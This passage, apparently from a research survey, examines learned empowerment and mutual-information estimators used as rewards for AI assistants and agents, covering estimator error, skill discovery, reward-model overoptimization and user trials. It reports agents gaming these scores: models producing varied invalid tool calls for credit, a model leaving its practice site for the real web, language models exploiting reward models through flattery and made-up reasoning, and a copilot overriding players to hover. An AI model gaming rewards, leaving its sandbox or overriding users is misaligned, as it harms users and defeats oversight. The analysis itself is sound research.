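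EELMA ranked the states much as the counts did, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94. It gave the shut-in agent a very low score and the agent with movable boxes a high one. Its values were less accurate. Its average in Gridworld was 0.149 bits, 11% above the counted average of 0.134. In the Tower of Hanoi it was 0.223 bits, 24% below the counted 0.295. The typical error for an individual state was 0.056 bits in Gridworld and 0.158 in the Tower of Hanoi, around half the average value in each game. An assistant that used such scores to choose between states would depend on the values for individual states.

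The count-based estimates have errors too, because chance patterns in a limited record inflate them. In a state with 100 visits, three actions and ten possible later states, this adds about 0.13 bits even if the actions have no effect. Part of EELMA's apparent underestimate in the Tower of Hanoi could therefore come from count-based estimates that are too high.

EELMA and the counts could also agree and both mismeasure control. In Gridworld, the agent's instructions name a goal square, but the observations list only the positions of the agent and the boxes. A step to the right therefore helps predict the agent's position much later partly because it reveals the goal, and both methods count that as influence.

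In another test, a small language model reworded each state in many ways. Counting then failed because it treated every new wording as a new state, and its average estimate in Gridworld fell from 0.134 to 0.011 bits. EELMA's average estimate was 0.155 bits, close to its earlier value.

The results for the reworded Tower of Hanoi contradict each other. The main text gives EELMA a typical error of 0.127 bits per state, which would be smaller than its error with the original format. But the appendix reports an average estimate of 0.025 bits, while the counts from the original format give an average of 0.295. If the average is off by 0.27 bits, the typical error can't be as small as 0.127, unless the two calculations weight the states differently. The appendix also describes a substantial decline in this game. One reason may be that some of the rewording was poor. For example, one sentence turned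 a stack of disks numbered 4, 3, 2 and 1 into "quadruple", "third", "pair" and "first".

The estimate also depends on the language model that encodes the text. On the reworded Gridworld, the typical error ranged from 0.034 to 0.054 bits across three encoders, and the smallest encoder had the lowest error. Retraining an encoder's final layers, or all its layers, made training collapse.

#### The score and success at tasks

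In the two games, agents with higher estimated empowerment generally did better. Without the instruction to reason step by step, the estimate fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in Gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, and rewards fell too.

The next test used WebArena, a set of practice websites where agents carry out realistic tasks, with four models on four sites. On the GitLab, Reddit and shopping-administration sites, the rank correlation between the estimate and the reward was between 0.83 and 0.94, although each figure comes from only four models. On the shopping site there was no clear relationship. The paper suggests that success there depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site.

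Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39. With so few points, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about one time in seven. Simpler measures, such as how varied the agent's actions were or how many states it visited, did worse, with correlations between −0.38 and 0.16.

The reward is also higher when a model completes a task in fewer steps. On Reddit, o3 completed 18 of 105 tasks and GPT-4o completed 15 of 106, but GPT-4o earned the higher reward because it needed about 14 steps per success, compared with about 20 for o3. GPT-4o's estimated empowerment was 0.71 bits and o3's was 0.39. Ranking the models by completed tasks alone would put o3 first.

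### What a high score meant when the agent failed

#### Varied error messages

τ-bench tests agents as customer-service staff who look up and change records by calling software tools. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner ran three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model on it. On airline tasks, where the models succeeded about 30% of the time, the score rose with size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74, and the reward rose in the same order. On retail tasks, where they succeeded only 3% to 7% of the time, the order of the scores was reversed. The smaller models invented many different invalid tool calls, which produced many different error messages, and EELMA scored this as influence.

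Suppose an agent invents eight tool names, uses them equally often, and each time gets back an error message that repeats the name. The calls and messages share 3 bits of mutual information, although nothing in the shop has changed. An agent that always makes the one correct call scores 0 because its calls don't vary.

This is mainly worthless control, because the agent does determine which message appears, but the message is no use to anyone. One could also call it overestimation, because EELMA is meant to measure influence on the underlying state, and an invalid call doesn't change the customer's order. But the critics received only the text. A high value may be an accurate estimate of influence over the text, and a better critic would not lower it.

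The same thing could happen to a person. A program that showed a different message for each of her mistaken clicks would give her a higher score than one that ignored them.

#### Runs that left the test site

On the WebArena Reddit site, Qwen2.5-32B did poorly at the tasks, but its estimated empowerment was about as high as that of GPT-4o-mini and o3. This was attributed to runs that left the practice site for the open internet. Qwen did this in 43 of 106 runs (40.6%), more than twice the rate of any other model. Of the visits to outside pages, 57% were to the real Reddit, 21% to a blank page and 18% to Reddit's help pages.

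Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner call the effect artificial inflation in one place and genuine but task-irrelevant control in another. The second description fits better, because a command to open an address does determine which page comes next, though this control is again worthless. They give no estimate that excludes those runs, so it is unclear how much of the score came from them.

They call the behaviour jailbreaking, but they also say the model seems to have confused the practice site with the real one. The runs show that wandering off can earn a high empowerment score. But nobody had trained the model to raise that score, so the runs can't show whether an agent rewarded with it would learn to wander off more often.

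#### Scores below zero

In the last case, the estimator itself was clearly wrong. A modified version of the shopping-administration site required agents to find a username and password before they could use it. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, logged in during 137 of 182 runs. The estimator gave typing a valid password an average of 0.210 bits and typing an invalid one an average of −0.152.

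True mutual information can't be negative, and neither can the true average for a single action, because that average is a Kullback–Leibler divergence between what follows the action and what usually follows. The estimated average for invalid passwords is therefore at least 0.152 bits too low, because of sampling noise, errors in the critics or both. For comparison, the averages for GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and o3 across the four WebArena sites ranged from 0.36 to 0.71 bits.

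EELMA's estimate is not a lower bound, although the paper calls it one to explain the negative values. Its errors can therefore be positive as well as negative. If it is accurate on average, the actions that score too low must be offset by others that score too high. A true lower bound can also be negative, and Reinhardt and colleagues show that theirs becomes negative when the model's error is larger than the true information, which mostly happens with short sequences.

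A negative error underestimates empowerment, but it can still cause misranking. The estimator correctly scored valid passwords higher than invalid ones, but it might score two useless actions differently, or rank a useless action above a slightly useful one. If one useless action scores −0.15 and another scores 0.1, an agent rewarded with the estimate has a reason to prefer the second, although neither gives it any control.

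## What happens when an encoder or agent is trained on the estimate

Researchers have trained image encoders and simulated agents to raise learned estimates of mutual information. These experiments resemble an assistant's situation more closely than accuracy tests do, because training can exploit any gap between the estimate and the true value. They don't involve a person whose control could grow or shrink, but they can show how an estimate rises and whether the encoder or agent becomes more useful as it does.

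### Encoders that cannot change the true value

The clearest demonstration is in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues, 2019). They cut pictures of handwritten digits into top and bottom halves of 392 pixels each and passed each half through an encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers. They trained the encoders to raise an estimate of the mutual information between the two outputs, using either InfoNCE or NWJ as the estimator with batches of 128. They averaged the results over 20 runs.

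In the first experiment, the encoders were invertible, meaning that the original picture can always be recovered exactly from the output. Such an encoder neither adds nor loses information, so the true mutual information between the outputs stayed the same throughout training. A perfect estimator would have given a constant value, but both estimates rose.

The estimates rose because the encoders put the shared information into a form that the critic could use more easily. Overfitting does not explain the rise, because Tschannen and colleagues measured the estimates on test pictures and saw no large gap between training and test values. This inflation did not require the estimates to exceed the true value, because a lower bound can rise towards a true value that stays the same.

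Another experiment used encoders that could discard information. They started out copying their input almost exactly, and the researchers added the same random noise to both halves of each picture. This shared noise counts towards the mutual information between the halves, so copying the input already achieves the maximum. During training, the estimate rose even though the encoders became steadily harder to invert and suppressed much of the noise. In practice, training moved the encoders away from the maximum of the mutual information it was supposed to increase.

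### When a higher estimate comes with better results

Estimate inflation is not always harmful. Tschannen and colleagues tested how useful the encoded pictures were by training a linear classifier, which can only take weighted sums of its inputs, to name the digit from the top half. The classifier was right about 85% of the time on raw pixels, and its accuracy on the invertible encoders' output improved as the estimate rose. The encoders added no information, but they made the existing information easier to use.

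Mutual information does not guarantee this benefit. When the researchers trained an invertible encoder of the same design to make classification as hard as possible, accuracy fell well below the level for raw pixels, although the true mutual information was still at its maximum. They also give the example of a PNG file, which contains everything in the picture, though a linear classifier would probably do badly on its raw bits.

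A tighter bound did not help either. The researchers compared a simple critic, which combines the two outputs through a single matrix, with a more flexible one that feeds both into a neural network. The flexible critic gave a higher NWJ value, and so a tighter bound, but its encoders barely beat raw pixels. The simple critic gave the best accuracy despite having the lowest value. The researchers also trained two kinds of encoder until both had the same estimate, either 2 or 4 nats. The convolutional network, a design suited to images, was clearly more accurate than the general-purpose one, even though both reach about 94% when trained directly to name digits. The estimate is therefore a poor guide to an encoder's usefulness unless one also knows which networks produced it.

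An assistant's closest equivalent to an invertible encoder is control over a display. Suppose an assistant rearranges a person's screen so that every change she makes to a document stands out. She can make the same changes as before, but the critic can detect them more easily, so the estimate rises. If she also finds them easier to see, she benefits in a way that mutual information does not measure. If the assistant instead marks each change with a coloured square that only the critic can interpret, she gains nothing. The digit experiments cannot show which outcome is more likely, because what is easy for a linear classifier may not be easy for a person.

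Tschannen and colleagues also made both InfoNCE and NWJ overestimate mutual information, using Gaussian data for which the true value was known. They gave all the pairs in a batch a common random component, redrawn for each batch, so the wrong candidates were no longer independent of the true pair. With independent pairs, both estimates stayed below the true value. Records of behaviour could cause the same error if all the moments in a batch come from one episode with its own arrangement of furniture. Some researchers choose related candidates on purpose because harder comparisons can produce better representations, but the estimate is then no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound.

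### Agents rewarded for recognizable behaviour

An encoder changes only the description of the world, but an agent can change the world itself. In a line of research called skill discovery, an agent receives a random label at the start of each episode, such as a number from 1 to 50, and learns to behave differently for each one. A discriminator, which is a decoder in the sense used earlier, guesses the label from the states the agent reaches. As in Variational Intrinsic Control, the agent's reward is

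r = log q(z | s) − log p(z),

where q(z | s) is the probability that the discriminator gives to the true label z after seeing state s, and p(z) is the probability of choosing that label in the first place.

With N equally likely labels, the reward reaches its maximum of log N when the discriminator assigns probability 1 to the correct label. For 50 labels, the maximum is 3.91 nats.

In skill discovery, the average reward is Barber and Agakov's variational lower bound on mutual information, with a known entropy because the system draws the labels itself. On fresh data, an agent therefore cannot earn a high average by exploiting the discriminator's errors. ESR's difference of raw scores lacks this protection. Because a high score in skill discovery is good evidence of high mutual information, researchers can study what agents do when they maximize mutual information without inflating the estimate.

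Training on a learned estimate can produce real control and teach an agent to ignore changes it cannot influence. Gregor and colleagues followed their 30-option method, Variational Intrinsic Control, with a second version that does not need a fixed list of options. In one test, the agent saw pictures of two handwritten digits. Its actions could change which digits appeared, but the handwriting varied at random. With 100 controllable combinations, the maximum was ln 100 = 4.61 nats, and the agent reached 4.6. In a four-room grid, adding two objects that moved at random did not change its score. On a 6-by-6 grid with three blocks to push, it reached 7.1 nats, equivalent to about 1,200 distinguishable outcomes.

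### Full scores without useful movement

In *Diversity is All You Need*, Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018) introduced DIAYN, a well-known skill-discovery method that applies the same reward at every state rather than only at the end. They warned that two skills need only a slight difference in states to be distinguishable and so to earn the reward. To push the skills further apart, they also rewarded the agent for acting as randomly as possible while keeping each skill recognizable.

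"Diversity Is All You Need" reports that a simulated half cheetah (a two-legged runner) learned to run forwards and backwards and to do flips, and that a one-legged hopper learned to hop in both directions. On several standard tasks, at least one of the learned skills solved the task, although the agent had never received the task's reward.

In *Intrinsically motivated option learning*, Božić, Tadić and Nikolić (2022) could reproduce only part of this. With 50 labels, their hopper learned to stride and to tiptoe in place, but they considered none of the half cheetah's 50 skills meaningful. The cheetah held still poses for entire episodes, sometimes lying on its back, while the discriminator's loss indicated that it had solved its objective.

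They attribute the difference partly to the rules of the simulations. If the hopper falls, the episode ends, and the few states it reaches before falling look much alike under every label, so it has to keep its balance for its label to be recognizable. The half cheetah can fall without ending the episode. It can still vary the 17 numbers that make up its state while lying down, and fifty slightly different poses are enough for the full 3.91 nats.

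The cheetah also loses most of its future options by lying on its back, but the reward does not reflect this loss because the label stays the same for the whole episode. Božić and colleagues argue that if the agent had received new labels during the episode, the labels it received while stuck would have been hard to tell apart, and it would have earned less reward for them. ESR remeasures the person's influence at every step, so with accurate critics it should reflect at least part of such a loss.

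In *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2022) measured the distance between agents' starting and final states, using every variable in the state. On the half cheetah and a four-legged "ant", agents trained with DIAYN or a related method, DADS, ended up closer to their starting states than agents acting at random. The learned skills were also tested on a course where the cheetah had to jump over hurdles, and both methods did worse after 2 million training episodes than after 500,000. Park and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but Božić and colleagues, who were not, also found motionless cheetahs.

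The problem also occurs when the agent sees only images. In *Relative Variational Intrinsic Control*, Baumli, Warde-Farley and colleagues (2020) trained 16 skills on a simulated arm with two joints. Under the older method, each skill moved the arm to one final position wherever it started, and the arm rarely opened because the agent could satisfy the objective without opening the arm.

### Trivial information and estimator error

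Most of this is worthless control rather than overestimation. The poses do reveal the label, so an exact calculation of the mutual information would also give the maximum value. Mutual information depends only on whether outcomes can be told apart. If the discriminator can always distinguish two skills, they share ln 2 nats with their labels whether they end 10 metres or a millimetre apart. *METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) attributes the limited range of learned skills to this insensitivity to distance, and some later methods therefore build a measure of distance into the objective.

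Estimator error can still influence which behaviour the agent chooses. Suppose the cheetah could learn either 50 gaits or 50 poses, and that both sets identify the label perfectly, for a true value of 3.91 nats. A discriminator might give the true label a probability of 0.8 for the gaits, which are harder to tell apart while the animal is moving, and 0.99 for the poses. The gaits then earn 3.69 nats and the poses 3.90, so the agent learns the poses. Neither estimate is too high, but they differ even though the two sets are equally informative. Park and colleagues similarly explain that predictable, static behaviour lets the discriminator recover the label more accurately. This may also help explain why different laboratories got different results from DIAYN, since many behaviours reach the same maximum and details of training can affect which one the agent learns.

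A theorem in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) shows that removing estimator error would not solve the problem. In its example, an agent has two equally likely skills and can begin by consulting a source of information or by taking one of two labelled actions, one for each skill. The first skill consults the source with probability 2s and otherwise takes its labelled action. The second always takes its labelled action. The next state always identifies the skill, so the score is at its maximum for every s between 0 and 1/2. An agent that maximizes the objective exactly may therefore consult the source anywhere from never to half the time.

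Recent papers on skill discovery treat the weakness as established. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) notes that minor differences can maximize the objective, and *SCALAR* (2026) notes that the reward can saturate once a classifier separates the skills perfectly. *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (2026) states that earlier methods have produced redundant skills, or skills confined to a small region, when states are described by many numbers. These statements summarize older experiments rather than report new measurements.

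*Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) examines where useful skills come from in five methods that rely on mutual information. It attributes their useful structure to something other than mutual information, such as recorded movements to imitate or rewards for jumping and climbing. In its account, mutual information mainly makes the resulting skills controllable through the label. Its proposed method gets this structure from competitive games.

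The evidence from skill discovery may not carry over to assistants, partly because skill labels are arbitrary numbers, while a person acts for reasons. If she mostly moves towards things she wants, an assistant that makes her actions more consequential may help her get them, which would fit ESR's gains in simulation. This is less likely when she has no settled goal, or when the assistant can change what she does. The assistant could then earn the same reward from many trivial effects of her actions as from a few important ones.

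Researchers have also applied skill-discovery objectives to language models. *UpSkill* (2026) uses mutual information to make a model's attempts at a problem more varied, in a setting where an automatic check can also reward correct answers. In text, the trivial solution would be especially easy, because starting the attempts for each label with a different word would be enough to identify the label. The reward for correct answers gives training a goal that mutual information alone does not.

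### Training on a difference of two predictors

Baumli and colleagues' own method uses a reward more like ESR's. One predictor predicts the skill from the first and last states of an episode, and a second predicts it from the last state alone. The agent's reward is the probability the first predictor assigns to the true skill minus the probability the second assigns to it. The agent therefore has to make the skill recognizable from the change between the two states, but not from the last state alone.

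As with ESR, this difference is not a lower bound on mutual information. The agent can increase its reward either by making the first predictor more accurate or by making the second less accurate. Baumli and colleagues acknowledge that they lack this guarantee but cite earlier work in which its absence caused no problems. In their experiments, the arm's skills became rotations that were consistent across starting positions. On most of the six Atari games, an agent that could use these skills learned faster than one using the older skills.

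This is modest evidence that an agent can train on the difference between two learned predictors without the reward becoming meaningless. But Baumli and colleagues subtract probabilities, which keeps every reward between −1 and 1. ESR subtracts unbounded scores, so one large error can distort the reward much more.

### Rewards that are too low

Discriminators also make errors that discourage useful behaviour. When an agent enters a room for the first time, the discriminator has no data about which skill leads there. A uniform guess gives a reward of 0, and a confident wrong guess gives a negative reward. With 50 skills, the reward is −3.00 nats if the discriminator assigns the true skill a probability of 0.001. The agent learns to stay where the discriminator can already identify its skill, even if a distant room would allow more skills.

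*Learning more skills through optimistic exploration* (Strouse, Baumli and colleagues, 2021) showed this in a grid of four rooms. The agent could reach 103 squares within an episode and had 128 labels, so it could have learned up to 103 skills, worth 4.63 nats. With the ordinary reward, it never exceeded 30 skills, or 3.40 nats, and hardly left the first room.

The researchers then trained two discriminators and gave the agent a bonus wherever the two disagreed, which happens mainly in places with little data. The agents explored all four rooms, and the best runs learned about 90 skills. A simpler bonus for rarely visited squares worked about as well in this grid. Using two discriminators without the bonus helped only slightly, so the gain came mostly from the exploration. The extra skills were useful, because agents with more skills could also reach more of the squares the researchers set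 as goals. Across 57 Atari games, the disagreement bonus again increased the number of skills, but a general-purpose novelty bonus did not.

An assistant making this kind of error would avoid an unfamiliar tool that could help the person, because the critic has not yet learned what effects her actions have when she uses it.

Some low values come from the definition of empowerment rather than the estimator. If empowerment counts only fixed sequences of actions, the agent must choose every action in advance and can't react to what happens. Gregor and colleagues tested this in a 25-by-25 grid of four rooms where the agent was sometimes pushed in a random direction. The score was equivalent to 4.7 reachable states when the agent committed in advance and 45.9 when it could react along the way.

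In another grid, wrong moves sent the agent to a trap, and the correct moves alternated from square to square. An agent that watched its position could cross the open area safely, but an exact calculation over fixed sequences of moves ranked a narrow corridor above the open area, so a perfect estimator of that quantity would give the same ranking.

### How chance affects the reward

The second version of Variational Intrinsic Control has an error of its own. It treats the whole record of an episode, including states as well as actions, as the agent's option. The reward adds up, over the steps t,

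log [ q(aₜ | hₜ, s_f) / p(aₜ | hₜ) ],

where hₜ is the history so far, aₜ is the next action and s_f is the final state. The network q guesses the action with knowledge of the final state, and p is the agent's own policy. Kwon (2020), in *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited*, showed that the full mutual information between the record and the final state contains a second term at each step:

log [ p(sₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ, s_f) / p(sₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ) ].

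This term compares how likely the next state was with and without knowledge of the ending. In a world without chance, both probabilities are 1 and the term is 0. But if a coin flip sends the agent left or right and it ends up on the left, the probability is 1 with that knowledge and 1/2 without it, so the reward omits ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats.

On average, the omitted term is a mutual information between the next state and the final state, so it cannot be negative. The reward is therefore too low by an amount that depends on the behaviour, and the shortfall accumulates over long episodes. An agent trained on this reward can settle on a suboptimal solution. In Kwon's noisy grid with 35 rooms, the original method failed to reach the distant rooms.

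Kwon proposed two corrections that both train extra networks to predict the next state. The corrected estimates are no longer lower bounds on the mutual information, but they approach the true value as the predictions improve. Agents using them reached the maximum in simple noisy worlds, and those using one of the corrections reached every room in the large grid. When Kwon added a task reward that was 100 times larger in one room than in the others, only the corrected agent found the best strategy, while the original agent settled for the nearest room.

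Whether this counts as fixing a bias depends on what the score is for. Because the record includes the final state, Kwon's target equals the entropy of the final states, so it counts chance as well as control. A button that sends the agent to one of a hundred rooms at random gets 4.61 nats, while two reliable buttons that lead to two different rooms get only 0.69. The original reward gives the random button 0, which is correct if the score is meant to measure control. In Kwon's grid, reaching many places happened to be useful. But an assistant rewarded with Kwon's target would have an incentive to make a person's life unpredictable. Similarly, ESR's critics give full credit to buttons that the assistant has rewired at random.

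### Reward-model overoptimization

The best-known evidence about training against a learned score comes from language models. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and then train the language model to raise the predicted score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people, so that the learned score could be compared with the standard it was meant to predict. As the language model moved away from its starting point, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the gap between the two scores kept growing.

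The size of the move is usually measured by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained and the original model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the relationship as

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where R is the gold score and the constants α and β depend on the size of the reward model and on how much data it learned from. With natural logarithms, the curve peaks when log d = α/β − 1 and is back at zero when log d = α/β. The second point is about 2.7 times as far out in d, or 7.4 times in divergence, so training well past the peak can undo the entire gain.

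The same paper found a similar pattern in methods that learn directly from preferences without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's choices between answers as the standard, and the formula fitted them with half the error of a simple quadratic in the divergence. A quadratic in d did about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the overall shape. Correcting for answer length, which such training tends to exaggerate, did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

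Newer work has tried to explain these results. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that earlier research often took the learned reward as given. It separately analyses how far a policy moves and how much preference data was used to train the reward, since the amount of data may determine how far the policy can safely move.

A newer experiment shows that the true score need not rise. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model on a reward for surface features such as citations and legal jargon. Over about 15,000 evaluations, this proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. In the second half of training, the proxy averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03. The proxy worked as designed, so this case resembles worthless control more than the errors of a learned model.

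### How far the comparison carries

Reward models and ESR's critic networks share a weakness. Their raw output is used as the reward, so a search for high scores tends to find cases where the estimate is too high. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how language models exploit such errors, for example with longer answers, flattery and made-up reasoning. An assistant that controls a complex interface might have as many options to search through as a language model does.

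But the formula for language models does not transfer to assistants like ESR's. Language model training starts from a capable model, and d measures the distance from it. ESR's assistant starts out acting at random and has to move far from that starting point before it is useful. Its critics also keep learning from new behaviour. An empowerment critic lacks the examples of human choices that a preference model starts from. The comparison is even weaker when the reward is a valid lower bound.

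Neither the ESR nor the EELMA experiments plot the empowerment estimate alongside a separate measure of the person's success over a long training run. Such a plot, similar to Gao and colleagues' curve, would provide the missing evidence.

Even that curve would not show the cause of a decline. The cheetah's performance on the hurdles fell with further training, just as a gold score does. But overestimation is an unlikely explanation, because DIAYN's reward is a lower bound on the mutual information and Park and colleagues trained the cheetah on fresh samples. The agent was probably increasing the true mutual information, which did not help it on the hurdles. Adding a third line for the exact mutual information would distinguish that case from an estimator error. In a small grid, researchers could compute it by counting.

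## Trials of assistants with human users

Researchers have tested at least four methods based on empowerment or mutual information in trials with real people. Each trial measured an outcome separate from the score that guided the assistant, such as successful landings or distance to a target, so the results can show whether users benefited. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* reports only simulated tests of ESR, so ESR is not one of the four.

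### AvE and the spread of possible futures

The earliest of these trials did not estimate mutual information at all. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, considered the existing estimators too slow for training alongside a person, so they used a simpler proxy. From the current state, the program simulates ten sequences of random actions and calculates the variance of the states where they end. The assistant's reward is

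R = task reward + c × spread,

where the spread is this variance and the designer chooses the weight c.

Unlike mutual information, the spread depends on how far apart the outcomes are and treats random variation as control. Suppose a pilot can reliably move a craft 1 metre to the left or right. The variance is 1, and the mutual information is 0.69 nats. If a gust instead throws the craft 10 metres to the left or right whatever the pilot does, the variance is 100 and the mutual information is 0. One peer reviewer of *AvE* (2020) asked what an assistant using this measure would do for a wheelchair user at a road. Jaywalking has many possible outcomes, while using a pedestrian crossing almost always leads to the other side. Du and colleagues acknowledge that using the spread as a proxy assumes equal noise everywhere.

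They also compared the proxy with a nearly exact score in a gridworld where blocks trap a simulated person and the assistant moves the blocks. The nearly exact score was the logarithm of the number of distinct states that 1,000 simulated trajectories reach. With either score, the assistant freed the person almost every time. But when she started in a corner, she needed 8.8 steps on average to reach her goal with the proxy and 5.2 with the nearly exact score. When she started in the centre, she needed 6.7 and 4.8. In the proxy's rare failures, the assistant moved a block onto the goal.

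#### The Lunar Lander study

Twenty people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. A copilot could override the player's commands. Its input did not include the flags' location, but it received the player's last 20 actions and a reward for landing in the right place. Each participant played 50 episodes with a copilot that also received the spread bonus and 50 with one that did not, without knowing the difference.

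Players landed successfully in 33% of episodes with the bonus and 17% without it (p < 0.0001). They also agreed more strongly that the bonus copilot made parts of the task easier. They rated the bonus copilot higher for control over the lander, 4.7 against 3.6 on a seven-point scale, but this difference was not significant after a correction for the number of questions. In several comments, players said the copilot steadied and slowed the craft but left them with less control over the side thrusters.

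The landings are a real gain, but the assistant optimized the proxy only weakly, with the weight c at 0.001. Du and colleagues had tried values from 0.00001 to 10 with simulated pilots and kept the one that performed best, so they used an independent measure of success to set the strength of the bonus. An assistant that does not know the task could not tune itself this way.

Most of the training also took place without the participants. Each copilot trained for 500 episodes with a simulated pilot that tended to repeat its previous action, then for 50 episodes with a person. A second reviewer of *AvE* doubted that the last 50 episodes changed the copilot much. The bonus had not helped that simulated pilot, which landed 37% of the time with the bonus and 38% without it. It had helped another pilot that often pressed the wrong button, raising its success rate from 9% to 31%.

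#### When the copilot would not land

When the weight on empowerment was too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. Du and colleagues list this as a limitation of the method and say that an assistant that mainly pursues empowerment can prevent landing altogether. The reviewer who raised the jaywalking example had predicted the problem from the formula. Near the landing site, more of the simulated futures end in the same place, so their spread shrinks as the player approaches her goal.

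A better estimator would fix only part of this failure. A craft on the ground has few possible futures, so exact empowerment would also fall on landing, and a strong enough reward for it would still favour hovering. The current estimate does not fall when the copilot overrides the player, because it measures the spread of simulated futures, which show how far the lander could travel no matter who is steering. An accurate measure of the player's own influence would fall to zero if her commands stopped having any effect.

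### MIMI and the closest test of the question

The closest test so far of a learned estimate with people comes from Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*. Their method, MIMI (mutual information-maximizing interface), learns how to translate a person's commands into actions while she uses it. It never learns what she is trying to do. The score is the mutual information between her command x and the change from the current state s to the next state s′:

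I(x; s, s′) = I(s; x) + I(x; s′ | s).

The second term is the user's effective empowerment over one step. Reddy and colleagues did not want to use it alone, because a person can type anything on a keyboard with scrambled keys that they can type on a normal one. They added the first term, which measures how well the situation predicts the command, because they assumed that people give less noisy commands when an interface is intuitive.

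The algebra partly defeats this purpose. Written as entropies, the sum is

[ H(x) − H(x | s) ] + [ H(x | s) − H(x | s, s′) ] = H(x) − H(x | s, s′).

The term H(x | s), which should have penalized confusion, cancels. Suppose four screens appear equally often, each requires a different one of four reliable buttons, and a skilled user always presses the right one. Her command is fully predictable from the screen, so the first term is 1.39 nats and the second is 0. For a confused user who presses at random, the first term is 0 and the second is 1.39 nats, so the total is the same. Effective empowerment alone would be worse, because it would give the confused user a higher score.

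#### The estimator

MIMI estimates this score with a relative of the NWJ bound:

I(x; s, s′) ≥ E[ f ] − E[ exp(f − a) ] − E[ a ] + 1.

Here f is the critic's score for a command and a state change. The first average is over true pairs, and the second pairs each state change with a random command from the record. The function a(s, s′) is a second network that offsets high scores, and setting it to 1 everywhere gives the NWJ bound. Reddy and colleagues train both networks on part of the data and calculate the estimate on the rest. Memorizing the training data therefore doesn't raise the estimate, which should not exceed the true value on average. ESR uses a difference between raw scores, which memorization can raise and which can exceed the true value on average.

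To avoid keeping people waiting, they stop training the networks after 1,000 small updates, whether or not the networks have converged. They argue that only the order of the scores matters when choosing between interfaces.

#### Scores on recorded behaviour

Before optimizing anything, Reddy and colleagues scored 540,000 recorded time steps from earlier studies. The five datasets covered typing by eye gaze, two gaze-controlled tasks with a simulated robot arm, and two Lunar Lander studies. The average rank correlation between the score and the task reward was 0.43. Each data point was one user with one interface, so some of the correlation may reflect skilled users who do well with any interface. In every dataset, the interface with the highest average score also had the highest average reward, but this is a weak test with only two or three conditions to rank.

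One Lunar Lander dataset at first gave a strong negative correlation. The dataset came from the shared-control method that Du and colleagues later built on, in which a copilot prevents crashes by ignoring many of the player's commands. Suppose a player chooses equally often between left and right, and the copilot replaces half of her commands with a coin flip. The information her command carries about the next moment falls from 0.69 to 0.13 nats. But because she stays in the air, she has more influence over where she eventually lands.

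Reddy and colleagues replaced the next state with the state up to 1,000 steps later, the maximum length of an episode, and the correlation became positive. Even an exact calculation over one step would have favoured an interface that obeys every command and lets the player crash, so the estimator had not caused the problem. They found the problem because they knew the task rewards, which MIMI is supposed to work without. They call the choice of time offset the main limit on the method's generality. ESR draws the offset at random, but its discount factor still sets the typical length, which is about ten steps for a factor of 0.9.

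The designers also decided what counted as an outcome. In the Lunar Lander data, the state was only the craft's horizontal position, and in the typing data it was the button the system selected. Flashing lights or varied error messages could not give an interface a high score, because the state did not include them.

#### Twelve people and a rotated mouse

In the live study, 12 people used a mouse to steer a cursor to targets while the interface rotated the mouse's direction by some angle. MIMI could change only that angle. It tried each angle for ten episodes, calculated the score, and chose the next angle using Bayesian optimization, which fits a smooth curve to the scores so far and picks a promising point on it. The first five angles were random, and no participant tried more than 30.

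Within half an hour, people reached targets much more efficiently than with random rotations and came close to the performance of a program that always moves straight to the target. Across users and interfaces, the rank correlation between the score and the task reward was 0.87.

The final angles clustered near zero, which left the mouse almost unchanged, and near 180 degrees, where moving the mouse left sent the cursor right. Participants could cope with the inversion. One described doing the opposite of normal, and found 90 degrees hardest. An ordinary mouse and an inverted one get the same score if people handle both equally well, though most people would presumably choose the ordinary one.

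Participants' ratings were less clear than their performance. They agreed that the system improved over time (5.8 on a seven-point scale, against 3.3 for the random interfaces). They also rated their feeling of control higher (4.9 against 4.1), but that difference was not significant.

The reason the score worked is less clear. If the cursor always moves exactly as the interface specifies, its old and new positions determine the command at any angle, so H(x | s, s′) is zero and rotation should hardly matter. The differences could come from how varied the commands were, or from times when the cursor was stuck at the screen's edge and different commands had the same result. They could also come from the critic's short training, which favours patterns that a network learns quickly. A person who steers straight from the centre to a target produces such a pattern, because the cursor's position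 already shows which way she is pushing. Reddy and colleagues did not separate these explanations. If the last explanation is right, the high correlation depends partly on an undertrained critic, and a more accurate critic could weaken it.

#### Eight parameters and one expert

In a harder test, the first author played Lunar Lander with hand gestures. The interface used eight parameters to convert the distances between the thumb and the other four fingertips into two thruster settings. After 200 episodes, the player usually avoided crashing and occasionally landed. The final interface could not fire the left thruster without the main engine, but this did little harm because the player was using the main engine to descend anyway. The result shows that the method can work for more than controlling a single angle, although the only player tested knew how the method worked.

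The largest interface in the experiments had eight parameters, a limit that Reddy and colleagues attribute to the length of a user study and the data their optimizer needs. With one parameter, 30 evenly spaced trials would cover the circle in steps of 12 degrees, so there was little room for a strange solution that scores well but serves the user badly. Picking the best of up to 30 noisy scores can still favour one that was high by chance, though the smooth curve reduces this effect.

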